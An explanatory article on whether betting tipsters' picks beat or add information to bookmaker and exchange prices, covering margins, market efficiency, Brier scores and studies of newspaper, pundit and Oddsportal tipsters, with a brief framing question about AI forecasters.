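# Do paid expert picks beat betting market prices, and what does that mean for AI forecasters?

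## Betting odds, tips and how forecasts are scored

A tipster, more often called a tout or handicapper in the United States, is a person or service that publishes or sells betting recommendations. In each recommendation, or pick, the tipster names one outcome to back, usually without giving a probability. Tipsters cover events that already have a betting price, from football matches and horse races to elections, and anyone can convert that price into a probability for free. The value of a paid pick therefore depends on what it adds to that probability. The same applies to AI systems, which researchers now score against market prices and companies now sell as forecasters.

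### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet of one unit returns, including the stake. At odds of 4.00, a winning €10 bet returns €40, for a profit of €30. Odds are fair when a bettor who made the same bet repeatedly would break even, which happens when the odds equal one divided by the chance of winning. To break even, a bettor must win half the time at odds of 2.00 and a quarter of the time at 4.00.

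Bookmakers offer less than fair odds. For example, a bookmaker might offer 2.00 on the home team, 3.50 on the draw and 4.00 on the away team in a football match.

| Outcome | Decimal odds | One divided by the odds | Corrected chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 2.00 | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| Draw | 3.50 | 28.6% | 27.6% |
| Away win | 4.00 | 25.0% | 24.1% |
| Total | | 103.6% | 100% |

One of the three results must happen, so true probabilities would add up to 100%. The extra 3.6 points are the margin, which is the bettor's cost. Dividing each figure by 1.036 removes the margin and gives implied probabilities of about 48%, 28% and 24%.

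The bettor's expected loss is slightly smaller than the margin. To get €100 back whatever the result, a bettor would have to stake €50 on the home team, €28.57 on the draw and €25 on the away team. The total stake is €103.57, so the loss is €3.57 on €103.57, or about 3.4%. Many online calculators don't divide by the total stake, as the Dublin economist Whelan notes in *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin*. The error is small when margins are low, but when the inverse odds add up to 150%, the expected loss is 33%, not 50%. Whelan uses the word "margin" only for the expected loss itself. Actual margins are often wider than in this example. In *Basics of Betting Markets*, Whelan (2026) uses the bookmaker Paddy Power's odds for Tottenham against Aston Villa on January 10, 2026, which added up to 107.5%, giving an expected loss of 7%.

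Dividing by the total assumes that the bookmaker has built the same margin into every outcome, which is often untrue. Bets on outsiders tend to lose a larger share of the money staked than bets on favourites, a pattern economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Where it holds, the simple correction overstates the outsider's chance. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) describes two alternatives. The Shin conversion allows for a share of bettors with inside information. The power conversion raises every inverse to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to one. For the match above, the power conversion gives 48.8%, 27.4% and 23.8%, which differ from the simple method's figures by at most about half a percentage point. The choice of method matters more for extreme outsiders.

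Margins also compound in an accumulator (called a parlay in the US), where the winnings from each match are staked on the next and one wrong pick loses everything. A bettor who expects to get back 96.6% of the stake on one match expects only about 84% on a five-match accumulator. Whelan cites figures from Colorado, where bookmakers kept 17.5% of the money staked on parlays and 6.7% on other bets.

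### Where the price comes from

*The Book Balancing Myth* (Whelan, 2026) argues that bookmakers estimate the probability of each outcome, add a margin and accept the risk. The popular account is that they set odds to attract equal money on each side and collect a riskless commission. The evidence on betting volumes favours Whelan's view. Levitt's 2004 study of about 20,000 bets on American football found that in almost half of all games, at least two-thirds of the bets were on one side. At a German bookmaker, around 80% of the money bet on whether football matches would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals went on more. The two bets had equal average returns, so the bookmaker had not shifted its odds to even out the money. A tipster who competes with a bookmaker's odds is therefore competing with another forecaster that has a lot of money at stake.

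Betting exchanges such as Betfair match customers who want to back an outcome with customers who want to bet against it, and charge a commission, typically about 2% of winnings on Betfair. *Betting Exchanges and Prediction Markets* (Whelan, 2026) presents a simple model in which people back an outcome when they think its chance exceeds the price, which is one divided by the odds, and otherwise bet against it. The odds settle where the two groups balance, so the price equals the median bettor's estimate. New information, such as a team sheet without two star players, moves the price within seconds because bettors rush to accept offers that are out of date.

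Exchanges are usually cheaper than bookmakers. A few hours before England played Serbia in November 2025, the best odds on the Betfair exchange had a margin of 0.8%, or about 1.6% after commission. Bookmakers' margins on the same match ranged from 4.7% to 8.5%.

Prediction markets work the same way but quote prices instead of odds. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 25 cents corresponds to decimal odds of 4.00 and implies a 25% chance. These markets cover politics, the economy and the weather as well as sport. The American exchange Kalshi charges a fee of 0.07 × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, which is 3.5% of the buyer's stake. Trading there costs less than betting with most bookmakers.

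Economists call a price efficient when it already reflects the available information. An efficient price can still miss the true value, but its errors are random, so no trader can exploit them consistently (Hubáček and Šír, 2020, *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*).

Betting needs a modified definition of efficiency, because the margin makes the average bettor lose anyway. Thaler and Ziemba proposed two in 1988. A betting market is weakly efficient if every bet in it has a negative expected return. It is strongly efficient if all bets on an event have the same expected return, so that no pick is better than any other. In a market that is weakly but not strongly efficient, a tipster can help followers lose less on average but can't help them make a profit on average. Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, expects bookmakers' odds to be of this kind, since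 a profit-seeking bookmaker in Whelan's model offers a better expected payout on favourites than on outsiders.

Whelan grouped Betfair bets on more than 200,000 football matches from 2022 to 2024 by implied probability, and in every group the share of winning bets was extremely close to that probability. Kalshi's prices are good but less accurate. In 313,972 prices that Whelan and two co-authors collected, cheap contracts won less often than their price implied and expensive ones won more often. Market prices are therefore hard to beat, but their accuracy varies between markets, so a tipster may have a better chance in some than in others.

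### Kinds of tipster

Much of the early research covers newspaper tipsters, whose picks come with the rest of the paper. In 2000, Forrest and Simmons assessed football tipsters in English newspapers. Amor and Griffiths, in *Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters*, extended the work to five newspaper tipsters in Melbourne.

Online communities produce many more picks, without pay. Members of Oddsportal, an odds comparison website, post picks, and the site ranks them by the return a bettor would have made on them but awards no prizes. For *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* (2018), Brown and Reade collected 1.79 million picks from 4,995 randomly selected members.

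*Tipsters and Addiction in Spain* (Gonzálvez-Vallés, Barquero-Cabrero and colleagues, 2021) describes a market in which tipsters post free picks on blogs and social networks and reserve what they present as their best ones for paying members on Telegram, WhatsApp or email. Spain's gambling regulator estimated that about 50,000 gamblers regularly followed such recommendations.

Social media accounts often give their picks away. Makinde, Onasanya and Adelakun (2026), in *The Statistical Profitability of Social Media Sports Betting Influencers*, studied three Nigerian tipsters with a combined 4.7 million followers on X and Telegram. Such accounts commonly earn money as affiliates, meaning bookmakers pay them for sending customers. One person may run a free channel, a paid channel and an affiliate deal at once.

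Oddsportal keeps every tip, winning or losing, while tipsters on social media can advertise their winners and leave out their losers. Makinde and colleagues got around this by downloading the tipsters' full Telegram histories, keeping only bets posted before the event, and checking each one against the bookmaker's record. Picks behind a paywall are harder to collect, which probably explains why the largest datasets cover free tips.

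### Hit rate, return and Brier score

The hit rate is the share of picks that win. It is easy to understand and tipsters like to advertise it, but it doesn't reflect the odds. Suppose a tipster picks ten favourites at odds of 1.20 and eight win, for a hit rate of 80%. A follower who put €10 on each has staked €100 and received eight payouts of €12, or €96. The return, which is profit or loss as a percentage of the money staked, is −4%, because at odds of 1.20 a bettor needs to win 83.3% of the time to break even. Another tipster who wins three picks out of ten at odds of 4.00, with equal stakes, has a hit rate of 30% and a return of +20%.

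Anyone can raise their hit rate without skill by backing favourites, and tipsters do lean that way. Brown and Reade looked at bets on the first-listed outcome of each event, usually the home win, and found that the average implied probability was 54.5% for the bets Oddsportal members picked and 47.7% for all bets.

Return takes the odds into account, but it also depends on how much the bettor stakes on each pick. The three Nigerian tipsters had hit rates of 24%, 10% and 6%, and all three lost money. Overall, they lost 25.24% of the money they staked. A follower who bet the same amount on each of their picks would have lost 38.27%, and the difference is due entirely to staking. Even the tipsters' bets at odds below 10 lost roughly 10%.

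Forecasters who state probabilities need a different measure, the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. For example, suppose the price gives the home team a 48% chance in each of two matches, a rival forecaster says 60% for both, and the home team wins only one. The price scores (0.52² + 0.48²) / 2, or about 0.250, and the rival scores (0.40² + 0.60²) / 2, or 0.260, which is slightly worse.

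A pick with no stated probability does not fit this scale. If a researcher treated each pick as a claim of certainty, a tipster who won six out of ten would score 0.40, far worse than a person who said 50% every time, even though those picks would earn a 20% return at odds of 2.00. Assuming the tipster wants followers to profit, we can infer from a pick only that the tipster believes the chance of winning exceeds one divided by the odds, so a pick at 4.00 is consistent with any probability above 25%. Studies of tipsters therefore mostly report hit rates and returns, while studies of AI forecasters can use the Brier score because AI forecasters can state a probability for every event.

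### Accuracy, added information and profit

Three questions about tipsters often run together, and the answers to them can differ.

Is the tipster more accurate than the price? To find out, a researcher compares hit rates or Brier scores on the same events.

A tipster can be less accurate overall than the market and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. Researchers check for this by testing whether the price and the pick together predict results better than the price alone, typically with a regression that economists call an encompassing test.

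A follower can expect to profit only if the information a tip adds is worth more than the margin and the tipster's fee, at odds still available when the follower bets. Which price makes a fair test is a separate question.

Spann and Skiera (2009), in *Sports forecasting*, compared tipsters with betting odds and prediction markets over three seasons of Germany's top football division. Odds and prediction markets were about equally accurate, and both strongly outperformed the tipsters. The tips nevertheless added information to the market price. In Brown and Reade's account of the study, the betting market alone picked the correct winner 53.69% of the time, and the market together with the tips did so 56.52% of the time. A bettor who acted on the improved forecasts would still have lost 9.08% because the margins were large.

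A positive return on its own does not show that a forecaster is more accurate than the market. *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?* (Wunderlich and Memmert, 2020) used simulations and data from three sports to show that a model can earn positive returns, by luck or systematically, while being no more accurate than the market. Hubáček and Šír explain that a bookmaker must quote a price on everything, whereas a bettor chooses when to bet and needs only to know which way the bookmaker's estimate is wrong. Suppose the true chance of a home win is 50%, and a bookmaker who estimates it at 45% offers odds of 2.10. A forecaster who says 70% is much less accurate than the bookmaker, with a worse expected Brier score (0.29 against 0.2525). But the forecaster backs the home team, wins half the time, and makes an average of 5% on the money staked.

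People who follow a winning tipster may still lose money. Some bookmakers restrict customers who win too often, although exchanges have no reason to, since winnings come from other bettors. The fee matters most for people who bet small amounts. If picks return 3% after the margin, a follower who stakes €1,000 a month gains €30, so a €50 subscription leaves them €20 worse off.

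## The case that the price already contains what tipsters know

Economists who doubt that tipsters have anything to sell argue from competition. Most of what a football tipster uses, such as recent form, injuries and the importance of the match, is public, and bookmakers and professional bettors lose money if they use it badly. A tipster who finds something others have missed can profit from it only by betting or by telling people who bet, and those bets move the odds. On this view, the odds already reflect a pick's information when a follower buys it, or do so very soon afterwards.

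### How competition corrects a price

Suppose the true chance of an away win is 40%, so that fair odds are 2.50, and a bookmaker offers 2.70. Anyone who estimates the chance correctly can expect to make 8% on each bet until the bookmaker cuts the odds. If the bookmaker instead offers 2.20 while rivals offer 2.40, customers go to the rivals. Reade (2014) makes this argument about English football in *Information and Predictability*, saying that bettors will either ignore badly set odds or exploit them. This works even if the average bettor is not well informed, because a few people with accurate estimates and enough money are sufficient.

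Gaps between prices also attract people who have no opinion on the match. In one of Reade's examples, a bookmaker offered 1.40 on Everton to beat Crystal Palace, while a bettor on the exchange Matchbook could bet against Everton at 1.39. Someone who staked $1 on each side would have gained one cent if Everton won and broken even otherwise. Across 7,622 English matches, such gaps appeared about 2.5% of the time for home and away wins and less than 1% of the time for draws.

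Evidence from American basketball suggests that bets improve a price. Bookmakers quote a point spread, the number of points by which the favourite must win for a bet on it to pay. They set it early on the day of the game and adjust it until the start. *Issues in Sports Forecasting* (Stekler, Sendor and Verlander, 2009) reviews work by Gandar and colleagues, who found that the closing spread predicted the margin of victory better than the opening one. Gandar and colleagues attributed the improvement to informed bettors, because little news about the teams is likely to emerge in a few hours. The improvement was statistically significant but too small to matter economically, which suggests that the bookmakers' first estimate was already good.

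Some sellers of picks act as if the odds will soon move to reflect their advice. *Cats, Mice, Handicappers, Touts, And Sportsbooks* (Edelstein, 2025) describes Right Angle Sports, an American service that texts its paying subscribers to prepare a bet and then confirms whether the bet is real or a decoy. Subscribers have about 20 seconds to get ready. This routine makes sense only if the odds move soon after the pick goes out. It implies that the picks contain information bookmakers respect, and that a slow subscriber gets a price that already includes it.

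However, in the LMU interview *What influences prices, and how prediction markets anticipate crises*, Martin Spann explains that a market price reflects a collective assessment only if participants have access to information, as they do for elections or the Oscars. When they have hardly any and all rely on existing forecasts, trading adds little.

### Odds under growing competition

If competition makes odds accurate, odds should improve as competition grows. Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005) tested this in *Odd-setters as forecasters* with nearly 10,000 English football matches from 1998 to 2003, when new technology and tax reforms were making British bookmaking more competitive. They compared the odds with a statistical model using fifteen seasons of data, including attendance, the importance of the match to each team and whether the team was still in the FA Cup. According to a summary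 by Kendall, an academic, the model was more accurate in the early seasons, but the odds were more accurate by the end. Adding the odds to the model improved its forecasts, so the bookmakers had information that the model lacked.

The odds still left out a good deal of public information. Betting on every outcome would have lost about 12%, which was the bookmakers' margin. Betting only on the outcome with the highest expected return according to the model would have lost just 0.2%. A model built from public data therefore recovered almost the whole margin, and without the margin the bettor would have made a profit. Bookmakers in those years posted their odds up to five days before a match and generally left them unchanged, which may partly explain why the model did better. Stekler and colleagues cite four other studies in which models contained information that such fixed odds had left out.

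Forrest and colleagues can show only that accuracy and competition rose together. Later studies partly support their explanation. In *Online bookmakers' odds as forecasts*, Strumbelj and Sikonja analysed 10,699 matches from six European leagues and found that odds had become better forecasts over time, though accuracy varied by bookmaker and league. Reade compared the Brier scores of William Hill, Ladbrokes and Coral in 2012–2014 with those Forrest and colleagues had calculated. The later scores were slightly better for home wins and draws and worse for away wins. Reade concludes that most of the improvement came during the years of deregulation. Brier scores also depend on how predictable the matches are, so small differences between periods are weak evidence either way.

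### Newspaper tipsters in Germany

Tipsters did much worse than the market in Spann and Skiera's German study, as the first section reported. The study covered matches from 1999 to 2002. The odds came from Oddset, the state-run bookmaker, and the prediction market used virtual money. The tips came from the sports newspaper Sport Bild, whose readers paid for the paper and not for the picks. Kendall gives the results for the 678 matches that all three methods covered.

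| Method | Correct picks | Return before the bookmaker's fee |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 54.28% | +16.20% |
| Betting odds | 53.69% | +13.49% |
| Always backing the home team | 50.88% | +12.44% |
| Tipsters | 42.63% | −0.19% |

The tipsters were right less often than someone who always backed the home team, but more often than random picks, which were right about 38% of the time.

Oddset's odds look less accurate when judged by returns than by hit rates. If they had been accurate, every method would have returned roughly zero before the fee. But the simplest rule, always betting on the home team, returned 12%, so Oddset had underpriced home teams. Bettors couldn't profit from this error because Oddset, as a monopoly, could charge a 25% fee, which would have turned the tipsters' −0.19% return into a loss of roughly 20%. The study is therefore strong evidence that these tipsters were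 poor, but weak evidence that a competitive price contains everything a good tipster knows.

The gain from combining tips with prices, reported in the first section, came mostly from betting only when the forecasting methods agreed. Spann and Skiera also tried a weighted average of the forecasts, which was only slightly more accurate than the best single method. In the 380 matches where all three methods agreed, the shared pick won 57.11% of the time. Betting on it returned 13.86% before the fee and 1.66% with a 12% fee, but lost 8.72% with the actual fee.

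That return before the fee is about the same as the return from following the odds alone on all 678 matches, and lower than the return from following the prediction market. This is probably because forecasters agree most often when there is a clear favourite, and clear favourites win more often but pay less. The higher hit rate therefore comes partly from choosing easier matches, and the tips themselves probably contributed little.

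### Online tipsters in England

Reade tested tipsters against a much more competitive price. The data cover five English divisions from 2011 to 2014, with odds from 58 bookmakers and three betting exchanges taken just before kick-off. The tips came free from members of Oddsportal. Reade treated the outcome most members backed as the tipsters' forecast, and the outcome with the highest implied probability as the forecast of each bookmaker or exchange. The table shows how often each was right.

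| Division | Exchanges | Bookmakers | Tipsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League | 55.91% | 55.26% | 52.69% |
| Championship | 45.39% | 45.34% | 43.46% |
| League One | 46.94% | 46.79% | 43.60% |
| League Two | 44.29% | 43.91% | 40.16% |
| Conference Premier | 49.08% | 49.16% | 46.24% |

The tipsters trailed the bookmakers and exchanges by two to four percentage points in every division, while bookmakers and exchanges were about equal. The tipsters' deficit was no smaller in the Conference Premier, the fifth division, and it was largest in League Two, the fourth. Tipsters might have been expected to do best in these lower divisions, which get less media coverage and where local knowledge should count for more. People searched Google for the Premier League more than a hundred times as often as for the Conference Premier. Bookmakers also took a larger margin on obscure matches, averaging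 8.6% in the fifth division against 5.4% in the Premier League.

Reade also treated the share of tipsters who backed an outcome as their probability for it. These probabilities had clearly worse Brier scores than the market's, at 0.242 against 0.206 for home wins in the Premier League and 0.315 against 0.228 in the fifth division. A regression of results on these shares implies that outcomes backed by 80% of tipsters happened about 47% of the time, and those backed by 30% about 32% of the time.

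This test is harsh on tipsters, and the hit rates are a fairer comparison. If every member thinks a home win has a 50% chance and the other two results 25% each, all of them will pick the home team, and the share picking it will be 100%. Their votes would then look far too confident even though each member had judged the match well.

On one measure, the average absolute error, the tipsters came out slightly ahead of the market in almost every case. This is a quirk of the measure, which rewards forecasters for ruling out less likely results. If a draw has a 25% chance, a forecaster who says 25% has an expected absolute error of 0.375, while one who says 0% has an expected error of only 0.25. Reade's tipsters benefited from this because they predicted draws much too rarely.

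Finally, Reade calculated the return from betting on the majority's pick at the best odds any bookmaker offered. It was a loss of 0.18%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The loss was much smaller than the average margin of about 7% because the bets were placed at the best odds. The tips added nothing, since betting on all three outcomes of every match at the best odds would have returned a profit of 0.37%. Few people could have achieved either return, because they would have needed funded accounts with dozens of bookmakers.

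### Commentators on American football

The largest comparison of experts with a market comes from the National Football League. In a 2007 study reviewed by Stekler and colleagues, Song and colleagues collected nearly 18,000 forecasts for the 2000 and 2001 seasons from 70 sports commentators, who were media experts rather than sellers of picks. The commentators and statistical systems both named the winner about 62% of the time, while the betting market's favourite won 66% of the time. In a separate study of 1994–2000, the sports editor of the New York Times was right 60% of the time, against about 65% for the market.

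Most people who bet on the sport, however, bet against the point spread rather than on the winner. Bookmakers set the spread so that both sides have roughly an even chance. Bettors risk $11 to win $10, so they need to be right 52.4% of the time to break even. The commentators were right 50% of the time, the same as flipping a coin. We would expect this result if the spread already reflected everything the commentators knew.

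### Experts and random bets in Norway

A Norwegian study found that experts can win twice as often as chance without earning anything from it. In *Tipping på odds*, Steinkopf, Utvåg and colleagues (2011) collected the weekly betting tips of nine experts in Norwegian media in 2008 and 2009. The tips were free and covered the odds game of Norsk Tipping, the country's main betting company. Each coupon combined up to ten matches, and a bettor had to get all of them right to win. For comparison, the researchers had a computer bet at random on the same combinations of matches.

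The experts won 108 of their 568 coupons, or about 19%, and the random bets won 53, or about 9%. Both got back 0.67 kroner for every krone staked. The experts won more often because they picked favourites, which had lower odds. Only about a quarter of their picks had odds above 1.90, compared with almost three-quarters of the random ones. This is how a market that is strongly efficient in Thaler and Ziemba's terms should behave. All bets lose the same share of the stake, so an expert can win more often only by accepting smaller winnings.

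The two returns match partly by luck. Payouts on such coupons vary so much that, going by the spread the researchers report, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 30% of the stake. One expert, at the newspaper Dagbladet, did make a profit, with 1.34 kroner back per krone over 70 coupons, but it came from a single coupon at odds of 36. The other 69 returned about 0.84 kroner per krone.

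Random betting is also easier to beat than the price. The study shows that the experts knew which teams were likely to win, but anyone could have learned that from the odds.

### Pundits who made a profit

Some evidence favours the experts. *Expert performance and crowd wisdom* (Butler, Butler and Eakins, 2021) examined predictions over three Premier League seasons and found that former professional players forecast better than laypeople. The pundits' predictions made a positive return, while those of the laypeople and of the crowd as a whole lost money. A blog post, *How are Lawrenson and Merson beating the market?* (2017), found a similar result for two television pundits, Mark Lawrenson and Paul Merson. Lawrenson's predictions returned 8% per match on average, and the post estimates the chance of doing so well by luck at about 1 in 500. Both pundits gave their predictions for free, and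 neither professed to follow a system.

These findings count against the strong version of the argument because it should hold best in the Premier League. Reade found the lowest margins there, and the league attracts the most attention. A pundit who profits there has apparently found information that well-funded competitors missed.

Some pundits will always be ahead, even if none of them has any skill. A 1-in-500 result is impressive for a pundit chosen in advance, but among 50 pundits with no skill, the chance that at least one has such a record is about 10%. Returns on Oddsportal ranged from −72.4% to +291.9% in Reade's data, and the top figure is not a sound measure of skill. In *Consensus, Diversity and the Wisdom of the Crowd*, Allen and Webber (2025) asked customers of two Bristol pubs to predict the final positions of all 20 Premier League clubs, and compared their predictions with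 pundits' forecasts and bookmakers' odds. There were 33 entries in one season and 39 in the next. Some customers did better than both the pundits and the bookmakers, and the researchers leave open whether those customers were talented or lucky.

Luck is a less convincing explanation for the result reported by Butler and colleagues, who studied pundits as a group over three seasons. But the two positive results cover a single league and a few people, while the studies that favour the price cover tens of thousands of forecasts in several sports and countries. The typical free tipster is probably less accurate than a competitive price, though a few experts may be exceptions.

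### What a lower hit rate leaves open

Most of these studies only compare how well tipsters and prices did, but a tipster can do worse than the price and still add information to it. Suppose the price gives the home team a 60% chance in each of 100 games, in a sport without draws. A tipster backs the home team in 50 games and the away team in the other 50. The home team wins 65% of the games in which the tipster backed it and 55% of the rest. The tipster is right in 55 games, fewer than the 60 that someone would get right by always picking the favourite.

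Followers of this tipster can tell the 65% games from the 55% games, which have the same odds, but they may still lose money. If the bookmaker's implied probabilities add up to 110%, the odds on each home team are about 1.52. Betting on the home team in all 100 games loses about 9% of the money staked on average, and betting on it only when the tipster does loses about 1.5%.

In a 1979 study described by Stekler and colleagues, Figlewski tested whether handicappers' picks in American horse racing contained information missing from the odds. The picks won 28.7% of the time, almost as often as the betting favourites, which won 29.4%. Adding the picks to the odds did not significantly improve the forecast. This result is stronger evidence than any gap in hit rates that the price already contains what tipsters know, though a lack of significance does not prove that the picks were worthless. Brown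 and Reade ran the same kind of test on a far larger set of free picks and reached the opposite conclusion.

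## The case that picks add information to the price

Tipsters who are less accurate than the price can still be worth following if their picks contain information missing from the price. Economists test this by comparing outcomes that had the same price and checking whether the ones a tipster picked won more often.

### The encompassing test

The researcher needs three facts about each of a large number of past bets: whether it won (1) or lost (0), its implied probability, and whether the tipster picked it (1) or not (0). With many tipsters, the last figure can be the share of them who picked it. A regression then finds the values of a, b and c that predict the results best:

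result = a + b × implied probability + c × pick + error

If the price already reflects everything the tipster knows, c is about 0. If c is 0.02, outcomes the tipster picked win 2 percentage points more often than unpicked outcomes at the same price. A negative c is also informative, because it is a reason to avoid the tipster's picks.

Reade, Singleton and Brown (2020), in *Evaluating Strange Forecasts*, run the test in both directions by regressing each forecast's errors on the other forecast. The price encompasses the tipster's picks if it helps explain the tipster's errors but the picks don't help explain the price's errors. If each helps explain the other's errors, combining the two gives a better forecast than either alone.

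### How a worse forecaster can improve the price

Suppose the price implies that the home team has a 50% chance in every match, but its true chance is 60% in half of the matches and 40% in the rest. A tipster can tell which matches are which but exaggerates, saying 80% where the true chance is 60% and 20% where it is 40%.

| Forecast | When the true chance is 60% | When the true chance is 40% | Expected Brier score |
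|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Tipster | 80% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Two-thirds price, one-third tipster | 60% | 40% | 0.24 |

The tipster's score is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8², or 0.28, in the 60% matches and the same in the 40% matches. The tipster is therefore a worse forecaster than the price. But comparing only their accuracy would miss that the blend scores 0.24, the best possible score, because it gives the true chance in every match.

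An encompassing test estimates the right weight for a tipster's forecast. When the forecast of a home win rises 60 points, from 20% to 80%, the home team's share of wins rises only 20 points, from 40% to 60%, so the coefficient on the forecast is one-third.

Even a 0.01 improvement in the Brier score can be worth a lot of money. If a bookmaker offers 1.90 on both teams in a sport without draws, a bettor without the tipster's picks loses 5% on average. A bettor who backs the home team when the tipster says 80% and the away team when the tipster says 20% wins 60% of the time and makes 14%.

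### Why it helps to make different mistakes

A bettor can also profit from a poor forecast used on its own, and Hubáček and Šír show that it helps if the forecast's mistakes differ from the bookmaker's. In one of their examples, each team has a 50% chance of winning, but the bookmaker gives the home team only a 30% chance and offers odds of 3.33 on it. If the bettor's model also gives it 30%, the bettor finds no bet worth making. If the model gives it 70%, the model is exactly as inaccurate as the bookmaker, but the bettor backs the home team and makes an average profit of 67% of the stake.

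A tipster who reads the same news as the bookmaker and reaches the same conclusions is of little use, however accurate. The bettor also has to stake cautiously. Many professional gamblers set their stakes with the Kelly criterion, a formula designed to make their money grow as fast as possible in the long run. Hubáček and Šír prove that bettors who follow it in full gain only if their probabilities are more accurate than the market's. Bettors whose probabilities are no better than the market's can still profit by staking more cautiously, for example by betting half the Kelly stake or the same small amount every time. Equal stakes suit picks because picks rarely come with a probability.

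A tipster's disagreements with the market help only if they contain some information. Hubáček and Šír also calculate that in a hypothetical market where the true chance, the price and the bettor's estimate are all random numbers, the bettor would choose the right side two times out of three, because a low random price is usually too low and almost any estimate improves on it. Real prices are much more accurate. In Whelan's Betfair data, outcomes priced at 30% win about 30% of the time, so someone who picks among them by tossing a coin will often disagree with the market and gain nothing.

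Hubáček and Šír tried their idea on 9,093 NBA basketball games from 2006 to 2014. They trained a neural network on basic player statistics, such as shots and passes, which bookmakers also have. Then they added a penalty for agreeing with the bookmakers' probabilities and gradually increased it. The bookmakers' favourite won about 69% of the games.

| Weight of the penalty | Winners named correctly | Return with equal stakes | Return with stakes adjusted for risk |
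|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | +0.4% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | +1.7% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | +1.1% |
| 1.0 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

Up to a point, the network made better bets as it became less accurate. This is good evidence that disagreement with the market has value, but weaker evidence that the method makes money. Hubáček and Šír developed their theory mainly for equal stakes, with which every version of the network lost money. The profits from adjusted stakes were small, and the researchers estimated the uncertainty in those profits by training the network ten times and betting on the same games each time, which leaves out the luck in the games.

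### Newspaper tipsters

Forrest and Simmons (2000), in *Forecasting sport*, looked for this kind of information in the football tips of three English newspapers. According to Reade and colleagues, the tipsters did better than random picks but tended to do worse than always backing the home team. They also failed to use easily found public information, and seemed to rely mostly on information already in one another's forecasts.

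Even so, Brown and Reade report that the betting market's forecasts improved when combined with these tips. Spann and Skiera's German study also found an improvement from combining the two, but the tips probably contributed little to it.

In 2003, Amor and Griffiths compared five Melbourne tipsters, who covered Australian football, with a logit model, which estimates the probability of each result. Most of the tipsters met simple performance standards, but they did not make full use of public information, and only two appeared to have useful information of their own.

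Only two of the five tipsters succeeded, and the statistical model they were tested against is a fairly weak benchmark. Information missing from a statistical model may still be in the odds. Forrest and colleagues found this in English football, where adding the odds to a detailed model improved its forecasts. The two Melbourne tipsters may have known only what any bookmaker knew.

Tests against betting odds have given mixed results. Brown and Reade cite a 2011 study by Herzog and Hertwig that found that ordinary people's predictions added nothing to betting prices. They also cite studies in which researchers earned positive returns on football using the tone of posts on Twitter, or the transfer values that users of the website Transfermarkt assign to players.

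### Amateur tipsters on Oddsportal

Brown and Reade's own study is by far the largest. It covers 1.79 million picks by 4,995 Oddsportal members on 231,842 sporting events from January 2012 to January 2017. They chose the members at random because the site's highest-ranked tipsters would have included many who had been lucky. To avoid counting the same event twice, they kept only bets on the first-listed outcome, which left 310,127 bets. They calculated implied probabilities from the average bookmaker odds without removing the margin.

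They found that an outcome backed by most of the tipsters was 1.6 percentage points more likely to happen than one at the same price without a majority behind it. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an estimate, was 0.17 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The advantage grew steadily with the share of tipsters who backed the outcome, with no jump when the share passed one half.

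The result also held on new data. Brown and Reade estimated the regression on bets up to April 2015 and used it to forecast later ones. Including the tips lowered the average squared error from 0.20506 to 0.20500, a statistically significant improvement, but only about 0.03%.

Small studies cannot detect an effect of this size. A study of 678 matches, like the German one, would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, more than twice the effect. Some of the studies that found nothing in tipsters' picks may have been too small.

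Brown and Reade then calculated what a bettor would have earned by staking the same amount on every bet of a given kind.

| Bets | Number | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| All bets | 310,127 | −2.278% |
| Most tipsters backed the outcome | 142,875 | +0.006% |
| The same, with at least two tips | 68,339 | +1.317% |
| Most experienced tipsters backed it, with at least two tips | 74,013 | +0.824% |
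| Most skilled tipsters backed it, with at least two tips | 74,028 | +1.117% |

More than half of the events had only one tip, which counted as a majority. The figures in the table imply that following these lone tips would have lost about 1.2%. A single amateur's pick therefore contained some information, but not enough to cover the margin. The profit came only from picks on which several people agreed.

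### Skilled and experienced tipsters

The last two rows of the table matter most for anyone thinking of paying a tipster, because sellers of picks advertise their experience and past results. Brown and Reade called tipsters experienced if they had posted more tips than the median tipster on the same event, and skilled if their past return was higher than the median's. Following only experienced or skilled tipsters returned slightly less than following everyone, although the differences were not statistically significant.

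One explanation, which Brown and Reade favour for their result, is that a varied crowd forecasts better than a small group of good forecasters. Davis-Stober (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, asks whether a group gains more from another highly skilled member or from a less skilled one who makes systematically different predictions. Brown and Reade note, though, that researchers in other settings have improved a crowd's forecasts by selecting its most accurate members.

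Past returns are also a poor guide to skill. The return on a single bet in these data has a standard deviation of about 100%, because most bets either lose the whole stake or roughly double it. After 100 tips, a tipster's average return is still uncertain by about 10 percentage points, while the crowd's advantage is only about 3 points. Many of the tipsters Brown and Reade classed as skilled had probably just been lucky. Their test shows that splitting the crowd in half by past results is useless, but not whether a few members had skill that a longer record would reveal.

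### How much the crowd's advantage is worth

*Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (2023) cites Brown and Reade as showing that amateurs outperformed bookmakers "in real-money sports bets". But Brown and Reade placed no bets and calculated the returns from archived odds, so a bettor might not have been able to earn them.

The 1.317% return has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which puts the true figure between 0.6% and 2.1%, so luck is not the main problem.

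Some of the improvement over the average bet comes from the odds rather than the tipsters' judgement. Brown and Reade describe a slight bias against favourites in their data, but they look only at the coefficient on the price. With the constant included, their estimates give a loss of about 2.8% on a bet at an implied probability of 20%, and about 1.6% at 54.5%, the average for tipsters' picks. Tipsters mostly avoided outsiders, so 1.6% is a fairer baseline than 2.3%. The crowd still beat that by almost three percentage points.

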